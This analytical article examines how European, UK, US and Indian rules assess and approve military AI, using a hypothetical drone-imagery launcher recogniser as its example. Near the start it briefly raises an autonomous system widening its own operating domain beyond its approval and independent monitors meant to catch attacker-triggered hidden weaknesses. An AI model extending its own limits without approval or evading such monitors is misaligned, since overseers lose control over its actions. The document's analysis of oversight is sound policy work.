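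The fallback must also be safe. A drone can send its pictures to an analyst, but a missile close to its target may have no safe alternative left. The agency warns against relying on people as the ultimate failsafe. In one of its fictional scenarios, AI handles a difficult phase of flight so often that the pilot loses the skill to do it. The AI then switches off in wind shear, when the pilot most needs that skill. The agency wants developers to study how people cope as the backup when they are tired or bored, or when a communications link fails. Developers should do these studies before approval, so runtime assurance still depends on advance testing.

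The agency proposes to study when an autonomous system may extend its own ODD without direct human intervention. Such an extension carries a further risk because the assessor's evidence covers only the original ODD. A system that widened its ODD alone would be operating outside its approval, unless the original assessment had set firm limits on how far it could go.

The agency also suggests that an armed force might use foreign AI technology if an independent monitor could detect any unintended behaviour, including behaviour an attacker triggers through a hidden weakness. Testers could show that a monitor catches the faults they plant, but not that it catches every fault a supplier or an enemy might hide.

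### An engineering process for ethical requirements

For ethical requirements, the European Defence Agency recommends value-based engineering under ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard first published as IEEE 7000 in 2021. In its white paper, the agency objects to the usual lists of ethical principles because they leave out values that matter in defence, such as proportionality and self-protection. It also says the lists give developers no method for turning a value into a function or handling conflicts between values.

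Under the standard, a team first describes the system in plain language, including its purpose, its context and the people it affects. It then imagines the system in use worldwide and considers what good and harm would follow. The team names the values at stake, ranks them and turns them into "ethical value requirements". It meets each requirement through a software function or an action by the organisation, and looks for ways it could fail. Any threat to a core value counts as high risk and requires further assessment.

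If the recogniser's team ranks the protection of medical staff highly, it might require that a single person's mistake never cause an ambulance to be reported to a strike planner as a launcher. The software function could be a warning when a medical emblem is visible, and the organisational action could be a check by a second analyst. Imagining worldwide use might also prompt the team to ask what would happen if the enemy used the same software on ambulances from the team's own side.

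A "Value Lead", a specialist in ethics and technology, coordinates this work. IEEE, an engineering body, accredits Value Leads for a limited period and can strike them off for misconduct. The white paper also allows for an advocate to represent people who can't take part. This matters for the recogniser because civilians living under the drone's route will not be at the meetings, and secrecy may prevent anyone from consulting them. An advocate appointed and paid by the air force is a weak substitute for hearing from them directly, but is better than no advocate.

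A developer can show full compliance by following the process and supplying the required forms, or partial compliance by demonstrating either the process or its results. Compliance may prove that the team considered ambulances without proving that the recogniser seldom mistakes one for a launcher. The agency acknowledges that good indicators of ethical performance are scarce and calls for a method of testing ethical requirements. Until one exists, assessors will have to combine the process with ordinary measurements, such as how often the second analyst catches a mistake.

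The agency does not entirely follow its own advice about lists, since it offers 45 properties of its own and recommends that all systems satisfy the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One recommendation is that people should be able to use AI products regardless of age or ability. It was apparently carried over from civilian guidance and has little obvious relevance to a system for finding missile batteries.

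### Gaps in the standards, and NATO's work

The European Defence Agency's *Standards and Regulations Annex* (2025) lists 56 standards relevant to trustworthy military AI. Twenty-eight of them were still unfinished in May 2025. The list includes standards for cars, civil aircraft and railway signalling, but none written specifically for defence.

The European Defence Agency finds that most existing standards are general-purpose and that most work on trustworthy AI is limited to supervised learning. The standards also do not cover incremental qualification or training on the small datasets that armed forces often have. The agency suggests filling gaps in the data with synthetic images or adapting civilian models, but says developers need ways to measure how realistic the synthetic data are. Without such measures, a system trained to recognise launchers could perform well on computer-generated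 images but poorly on real ones.

The agency next proposes that a group of experts select the best existing standards and identify where new ones are needed. It also recommends a shared European register of AI risks in defence and a list of suitable test centres, drawn from an existing network of more than 300. The list may be the most useful of these proposals, since the metrics are of little use to a ministry that cannot test a system under realistic conditions.

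NATO has its own principles for responsible military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They serve as a baseline for its members and do not override national or international obligations. NATO's Data and AI Review Board, which helps members apply the principles, was also meant to produce a certification standard. In 2025 the European Defence Agency described the board's output as practical toolkits and guidance on implementation. It is unclear from this description whether the standard was completed, and toolkits that help a contractor examine its own system would not replace it.

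Under the agency's proposal, the air force and its contractor would have to link the recogniser's risks to metrics before the critical design review. They would also have to test the cropping program, network and threshold together, on both the contractor's computers and the drone, and monitor the system in flight. A certified Value Lead would oversee the ethical requirements. The air force would still have to set the pass marks and decide which tests a version retrained overnight could skip.

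## The UK Ministry of Defence's rules: risk ratings and required evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, binds the ministry's staff, unlike the European Defence Agency's white paper, which is not binding on anyone. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a rulebook for all the armed forces.) It applies from early research to disposal and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommendations. Because it is internal policy rather than law, it applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts.

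In a cover note, the ministry describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for applying it were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. They may also tailor requirements that do not suit their system, if they assess and manage the extra risk. A system could therefore enter service with some requirements unmet.

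The ministry's rules cover software that recognises objects in reconnaissance imagery, logistics planning tools and language models used in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office software. The ministry keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks this unlikely. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices outright.

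### Principles, ratings and approval levels

The directive puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022:

- Human-centricity: teams assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- Responsibility: named people answer for its outcomes, and humans exercise control by defined means.
- Understanding: the people who work with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
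- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge act to reduce unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

A team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and repeat it when a change in scope or outputs could alter the risk. It judges how serious a harm would be and how likely it is, then combines the two into one of five ratings. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

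| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or by exception ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committees for military requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

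The rating can override the ministry's usual financial thresholds, so a cheap piece of software may still need a minister's approval.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives "special attention" to AI used for kinetic effects (physical force) or in novel and contentious applications. Teams must refer such uses to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. On the most natural reading, a kinetic use does not automatically go to that level, and the decision could stay within one service if the team rated the risk as moderate.

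The Army might use AI to forecast which spare parts its lorries will need. Bad forecasts could be fairly common, but the usual harm would be a few lorries off the road for a week. A minor rating seems right, and the Army itself could approve the software.

The missile-battery recogniser could contribute to a strike on an ambulance. That harm would be among the worst the ministry has to consider, so a severe or critical rating seems right. The rating might fall to major if the team can show that such a strike is very unlikely. These ratings are guesses, because the public directive does not define the levels of impact and likelihood. It is also unclear whether the recogniser counts as AI in kinetic effects, since it helps people decide where to fire but does not fire anything.

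### The problem with rating residual risk

The ministry bases approval on residual risk, which it defines as the severity of a risk if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". But one of the main purposes of an assessment is to find out whether the safeguards work.

Suppose the air force's drones encounter 5,000 ambulances during a campaign. At the earlier combined error rate of one in 10,000, which assumes that analysts reject nine in ten false alarms, an average of 0.5 ambulances would reach the strike planners labelled as launchers. If the analysts accept every misidentified ambulance, the average rises to 5. If the test pictures also came from only 100 places and the assessor counts each place once, error-free trials rule out only error rates above about 3%, so the average could be as high as about 150. The software is the same in all three cases, but a team that assumes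 its safeguards work will report 0.5 and may call the risk unlikely.

The assumption also affects how closely anyone checks it. The ministry wants confidence in a system to match the risk it poses. A project with a low residual rating therefore goes to a more junior official, and its team can offer weaker evidence, including evidence about the safeguards that produced the low rating. The problem is worst at the start of a project, when the first rating is due and nobody has tested anything.

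Considering residual risk makes sense because it is the risk an official accepts, and because a team has more reason to build safeguards if they make approval easier. Almost every weapon is extremely dangerous without its safeguards, so a rating system that ignored safeguards would send nearly every case to ministers, who would have little time for each one. The ministry also requires senior leaders to review ethical risks with evidence and expert advice, and to halt the use of a system if severe harm is occurring.

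A better rule would rate each use twice, without safeguards and with them, and let the lower rating decide the approval level only after tests have shown that the safeguards work. The Australian government's civilian impact assessment includes part of this. Officials list the risks they rated medium or high before controls and explain how the controls changed the rating. A framework from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, separates risks that come with the task from risks that come with design choices. It treats tasks that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights as high-risk by default. Under either approach, an official could see how much of the recogniser's rating depends on the analysts.

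### The evidence a team must produce

The directive requires a team to keep three datasets. Engineers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the third to verify the model's performance. The ministry calls the second set "test data", though many machine-learning engineers would call it validation data.

| Requirement | Strength | What it could mean for the recogniser |
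|---|---|---|
| Keep training, test and verification data separate | Must | No site appears in more than one set |
| Collect verification data separately, including cases on and beyond the edge of the ODD | Should, where possible | New flights over new places, some in haze or light snow |
| Demonstrate performance across the ODD, at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases | Must | Flights at 2,000 and 4,000 metres, and pictures taken near dusk |
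| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD | Must | Snow pictures go to an analyst |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must | A version retrained on covered launchers still recognises ambulances |
| Show that the tests cover enough of the ODD | Should | A record of which terrain, light and launcher types the trials included |
| Monitor performance and surroundings in use | Must, at an "appropriate" rate | Regular checks of alarms against other intelligence |

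Regression tests, run after an update, are meant to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The ministry also requires teams to analyse any difference between the test environment and the operational one, such as a different processor.

The UK Ministry of Defence says data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. It uses "balanced" to mean suited to the model, so rare objects may need to appear more often in the data than in the real world. This is sensible for training, but in verification it would raise the share of alarms that are correct, as happened with the test set that was half batteries. The ministry also recommends that a team splitting one dataset check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This check has a similar weakness, because shuffled pictures of the same few villages would easily pass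 it, so it is very important to collect verification data separately.

Most of the tests are compulsory, but evidence that a team has done enough of them is only recommended. A team must demonstrate its performance targets to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The ministry doesn't set numbers for these levels, so two teams could choose different ones for the same risk and both claim to comply. For the ambulance limit of 1 in 1,000, testers need 1,609 independent trials without an error for 80% confidence, 2,995 for 95% and 4,603 for 99%.

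Where AI replaces people or older technology, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. To support that argument, someone has to measure the old error rate, and a system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it examines more objects. For example, if unaided analysts misidentify one ambulance in 500 and a recogniser misidentifies one in 1,000 but examines 50 times as many objects, the recogniser would make about 25 times as many such mistakes before anyone reviewed them.

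The directive is stricter about conditions outside the ODD than the EU's rules or the draft ISO standard. A team must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs it can reasonably expect from outside the intended design. Its assurance must also cover these departures from the design, which for many military systems may include those an enemy causes. A contractor who excluded covered batteries from the ODD would still have to show what the recogniser does when it encounters one. This requirement is demanding because the recogniser would probably do nothing, just as it would for an empty field.

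### Lost traceability

Engineers normally trace high-level requirements (what the software should do) to low-level requirements (how it should do it), and then to code and tests. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that in AI, and machine learning in particular, traceability in both directions is often lost at the low level, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets its requirements.

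The ministry instead requires proof that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For the recogniser, the air force might specify thousands of ambulance pictures from many places, with and without visible medical emblems. An assessor could check that the pictures are there and correctly labelled. This would show that the network had the chance to learn what an ambulance looks like, but only trials can show whether it did.

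When the risk is major or above, the ministry also expects teams to record why they chose AI over another approach. It uses the term "assurance risk" for the danger that the assurance process itself falls short, for example because requirements are vague or behaviour is unpredictable. This risk will be too great in some applications, and the ministry forbids the use of AI in them. It gives no test for identifying these applications, so the ban depends on someone being willing to admit that they cannot assure a system they want.

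### Whether tested performance can replace an explanation

The UK Ministry of Defence says that designers and operators may understand how a network learns, but that explaining one of its decisions in human terms can be difficult or impossible. In its view, "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", so testing is critically important. The ministry argues that officials can use test results to judge a system's overall risk and whether its benefits justify that risk.

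There is a good case for trusting a system that has done well in trials, even if nobody can explain its decisions. Armies use sniffer dogs on this basis, although no handler can explain why a dog stopped at a particular suitcase. An explanation also doesn't guarantee quality, since a simple program can be easy to understand and still be wrong half the time.

The best objection is that test results apply to conditions like those in the tests. To extend them to new conditions, an assessor needs some idea of what the system responds to. Suppose every battery in the air force's pictures had arrived recently and left fresh tyre tracks on the grass. The network could learn to detect the tracks, and would find 95% of batteries in training and verification because the tracks are in both sets of pictures. To predict that it would fail once the enemy started raking the grass, an assessor would need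 to know about the tracks as well as the 95% result.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) makes the general point that adversaries and field conditions can undermine an assurance argument that rests on testing alone. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) likewise argues that assurance must address distribution shift and changing operations, and cannot rest on static test accuracy. AI agents make assurance harder. Richard and colleagues list repeatable behaviour and up-to-date evidence among the testing assumptions that agents challenge.

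Testers should try raked grass, as the ministry could reply, but someone has to think of it first. Methods that measure which parts of a picture most affect the score could point to the tracks and suggest what to vary in the next trial. These methods explain a network only partially, so they can supplement trials but not replace them. The objection still allows opaque systems to be fielded, but it means that approval based on performance should cover only the conditions the testers sampled and should lapse when the enemy changes its behaviour.

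Individual decisions are also hard to check. On the flight with 29 alarms, the analyst knows from the trial results that about 20 are wrong, but not which ones. The directive partly addresses this by recommending that models give explanations and measures of uncertainty that their users can understand, and that an expert make additional checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. But if the analyst is the safeguard that lowers the recogniser's risk rating, help with individual alarms should be compulsory.

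### What has happened since 2024

The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years. The government's web page for it, *JSP 936* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), gives the publication date as 13 November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised edition appears to have come out by early December.

Part 2, the guidance on how to comply, is not public. *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams on a military ethics website, identifies it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and tells readers to ask their ministry contacts for access. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same site, describes a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2 that helps teams find out where they need more information. The directive leaves the risk assessment framework to Part 2, so outsiders cannot check whether a system like the recogniser would be rated major or critical.

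The Defence AI Centre, a unit of the ministry, gives more technical guidance in its AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook has templates for model cards (short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits) and for system cards, which cover the wider system. The handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

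The main official account of compliance is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen defence organisations have nominated such an officer, who oversees governance but does not test or certify systems. The ministry describes its progress as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. According to all the statements, the greatest challenge was the shortage of qualified and experienced people.

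The ministry also reports that governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is hard to assess because it does not publish how many systems have each rating, how many it has refused or halted, or how many fall short of the directive. The statements also come from the organisations whose compliance is in question. The staff shortage matters because an organisation without experts will struggle to challenge a team's claim that its safeguards work. Powell and Oswald (2024) warned that assurance can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise if the buyer's scrutiny is weak.

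Outside research is less positive than the ministry's own account. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Karner, Knack and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in assessing military technology generally, but called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues see assurance as standing still and thinking, and value it less than delivery. The researchers also found that some organisations in defence, security and policing had mapped their risk levels poorly, which left people unsure how much assurance a system needed. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but several of the problems match gaps in the directive.

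In a June 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They examined the directive's text, so their findings concern how hard the requirements are to apply, not how often teams break them.

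*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, finds that no concrete contractual terms support the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", and that standard contracts do not properly cover training data or model parameters. The ministry has set up an AI Model Arena to test suppliers' models under varied and adversarial conditions, but CSIS notes that it lacks permanent status and a defined way to feed its results into later monitoring. Without this, an air force could not easily tell whether a recogniser in service had become worse than the version it bought.

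Pressure for speed has grown. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. In June the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether those controls include JSP 936. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the UK introduces military AI. On paper, JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, so transparency is the larger gap. The ministry could publish the number of systems at each rating without revealing what they do.

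### India's framework, and the recogniser under the UK rules

India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework and guidelines for the armed forces on 17 October 2024, a few weeks before the UK published its directive. According to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024), ETAI's five principles include reliability and robustness, safety and security, and transparency. These overlap with the UK's. IndiaAI, a government site, describes the framework as pivotal to India's plans for trustworthy AI in critical defence operations, but Gowri (2026) argues that India needs comprehensive regulatory mechanisms for AI in defence. ETAI therefore seems closer to guidance on what to evaluate than to the UK's system of ratings and approvals.

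Under JSP 936, the air force would have to rate the recogniser's residual risk and obtain approval at the matching level. A separate team would have to verify the recogniser on data kept apart from the training and test sets. The air force would also have to repeat tests of old and new behaviour after each overnight retraining, and show how the recogniser responds to launchers under branches, even though the ODD excludes such cases. It would still choose how much confidence is enough, and could lower the risk rating by assuming that its analysts catch most mistakes.

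## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the push for faster approval

In the UK, an ethical risk rating determines who must approve a military AI system. At the Pentagon, the approval a weapon needs depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. Senior officials must normally approve a weapon twice if it chooses its own targets, while weapons whose targets are chosen by a person go through ordinary testing and procurement. This rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is policy, not law, so the department can change it without the consent of Congress.

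The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 edition, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The new edition added a flow chart and a working group to advise the reviewers. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow.

### Which weapons it covers

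The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track objects, suggest targets, time its shots and steer itself to the target.

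An operator who picks out three launchers in a drone image and fires missiles at them is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator tells a missile to attack any launcher of a certain type in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for homing missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, so testing the missile alone cannot settle it.

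The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already govern cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion of unarmed systems is more contentious. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

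### Tests before and after fielding

The directive's test requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route they take. Testers must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who use realistic countermeasures. Hiding a launcher under branches is clearly such a countermeasure, so a contractor who built a weapon to attack missile batteries would struggle to justify leaving camouflaged launchers out of the trials, even if the weapon's operational design domain (ODD) excluded them.

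The weapon must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. Testers might jam the satellite navigation of a munition that searches a valley to see whether it stops when it can no longer determine where the valley ends.

For weapons that use AI, the tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. That ability would help an air force whose enemy has just changed its camouflage, but every quick change creates an untested version of the system.

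The directive aims to minimise failures, and defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures.

After a weapon's first operational test, further changes must undergo tests to make sure critical safety features still work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides what those tests involve. Each new or revised "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

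This suits software with a fixed list of modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining a neural network can change what it recognises in each mode without changing the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the rule as covering changes due to machine learning, which seems right because the general duty applies to "any further changes". In practice, though, the amount of retesting depends on what the test director's office asks for.

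### The two senior reviews

Three officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development, the stage at which full engineering work starts. They are the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the one for Research and Engineering. The directive lists what they must verify each time:

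| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations with the equipment, training and tactics have shown that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | The tests assess performance in those conditions |
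| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and so is a way to monitor changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Correction | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The first review checks a design and a set of plans. An aircraft's drawings tell an engineer a good deal about how it will fly, but the plans for a neural network reveal little about what it will recognise, so the second review matters more for AI. However, that review's entry on testing requires only that the tests assess performance, not that the results reach a stated level. The three officials can refuse a weapon that performed badly, but they must decide for themselves what level of performance is acceptable.

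An approval also applies to later versions of a weapon unless they differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. If the enemy starts covering its launchers and engineers retrain a munition to find them, both the algorithm and the expected countermeasures have changed. A strict reading would require both reviews again, which nobody could do overnight, so programme staff under pressure will be tempted to call the difference minor.

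### A gun and a munition on the flow chart

The flow chart shows which weapons need the senior reviews. One hypothetical example is a gun that protects an air base and its staff by detecting and shooting down attacking drones by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. Another is a munition that circles over enemy territory, uses a neural network to look for missile batteries, and dives on the first one it finds.

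| Question on the chart | Gun | Munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Does an operator supervise it while it defends a crewed base, vehicle or ship against objects in a sudden or massed attack? | Yes, so it needs no senior review | No |
| Does an operator supervise it while it defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects? | Not needed | No |
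| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects? | Not needed | No, so it needs both reviews |

The gun is exempt partly because an operator can't approve each shot if 30 drones arrive within a minute. The gun also stays near people who know the area, and it aims at machines. If the air force later let it fire at people climbing the fence, the exemption would no longer apply.

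The gun must still pass the directive's tests, but its exemption depends on human supervision. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that an operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage. A stop button meets this definition only if the operator can recognise a mistake in time to press it. If the gun takes two seconds to fire at a returning friendly helicopter and operators take five to notice the mistake, they cannot prevent the shot. Testers should measure both times before anybody relies on the exemption.

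Programmes that claim to be exempt from the senior reviews must document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs these reviews, but only when a service or agency asks. A service that wrongly classes its weapon as semi-autonomous may therefore never bring it to the reviewers' attention.

### Waivers, and how often officials have used the review

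In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver covers only these reviews, so the duty to test remains. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Congress therefore learns of a waiver after it is granted, and the weapon may by then have been in use for weeks.

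There seems to be no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The department must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so the committees may know more than the public.

The review may have had few cases to consider. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". It also describes unpublished targeting guidance from April 2026, in which the armed forces say that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. If they do, the review, which has no public record of results,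 will have to handle many more weapons.

### Fewer testers, and a board that can waive tests

The changes of 2025 and 2026 began in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work was redundant. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, this office oversees the standards for realistic trials, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. With half the staff, it will probably examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely, while more weapons come to rely on software that changes often.

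In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the aim was to get weapons to troops faster, so GAO treated better testing as a way to save time.

In Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by contrast, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The department tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system behaves as its users intend. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department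 now treats such barriers as operational risks and not just as bureaucratic inconveniences.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the department made for itself. The board can't waive the operational test that federal law requires before a major weapon goes into full production. But the department made most of the detailed rules on testing AI, including Directive 3000.09 and the manual on operational tests of AI. The strategy makes no exception for weapons, so the board could apparently waive the directive's tests, which the Deputy Secretary's waiver leaves in place.

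If the board dropped a test on its own authority, Congress might not hear about it. The duty to notify Congress applies to waivers issued under the directive, so the department could argue that the duty didn't cover the board's decision.

The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under the directive, the same official oversees the standards for developmental testing and is one of the three who approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. One office therefore helps set the tests and can excuse programmes from them. This may speed up decisions, since the people who waive a test will know what it was for. However, because nobody outside the office has to agree to a waiver, they have one less reason to resist pressure.

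In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, and measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. None of the listed measures directly counts errors or accidents, so a recogniser that analysts consult every day could score well even if most of its alarms were wrong.

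For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said the system's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

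Finding risks is part of an assessment, and some projects were at an early stage, so the fact that six found risks is not necessarily a bad sign. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a weapon can't pass the review before fielding unless somebody is ready to monitor it. However, the survey doesn't show how many of the 10 projects need that review.

The Pentagon's responsible AI division could help, but in February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the responsible AI strategy were still incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO*. Senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with this strategy, even though the department has carried out only about half of it.

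### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the government to speed up its use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's policy that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

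The department had apparently not published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 edition still seems to be in force. The department must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, even if it does not publish the change.

The memorandum also set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, for standard TEVV methods, including methods for "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". It doesn't define conformity verification, but the term most likely means something close to civilian conformity assessment. Sustainment most likely means that a system continues to meet its requirements in service.

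It is unclear whether these methods exist yet. The agencies had to submit them to two White House officials by the deadline, with publication to follow only "where appropriate". A finished set could therefore be secret, in which case contractors without the right clearance could not design their systems to pass it.

The memorandum's definitions suggest what the methods might require. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the methods follow the definition of robustness, testers would have to try a recogniser in snow and on covered launchers, even if its ODD excludes those conditions. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

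Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put the reviews into law. Their June bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would copy much of the directive and extend the reviews to AI capabilities beyond weapons. The Pentagon could then no longer waive the reviews just by changing its own policy. Each approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A contractor who retrained a network every month could produce 36 versions in that time, and small differences between one version and the next could add up to a very different system. The bill does require further tests after changes, but it makes the test director, whose office Hegseth has cut, responsible for ensuring them.

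The pressure on the reviewers is likely to grow. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations.

### Reusing approvals for counter-drone weapons

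A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how the department could speed up approvals without abandoning tests. It covers systems that many bases urgently need to detect drones or bring them down. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as a response to delays in safety reviews and in permission to use radio frequencies. Like the gun on the air base, many of these systems would also be exempt from the senior reviews.

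Officials must now use earlier approvals, test results and safety measures from other services or agencies when they assess a comparable system. They may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Where testing indicates low or manageable risk, they must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals before the remaining paperwork is complete. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use the weapons, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the department's announcement.

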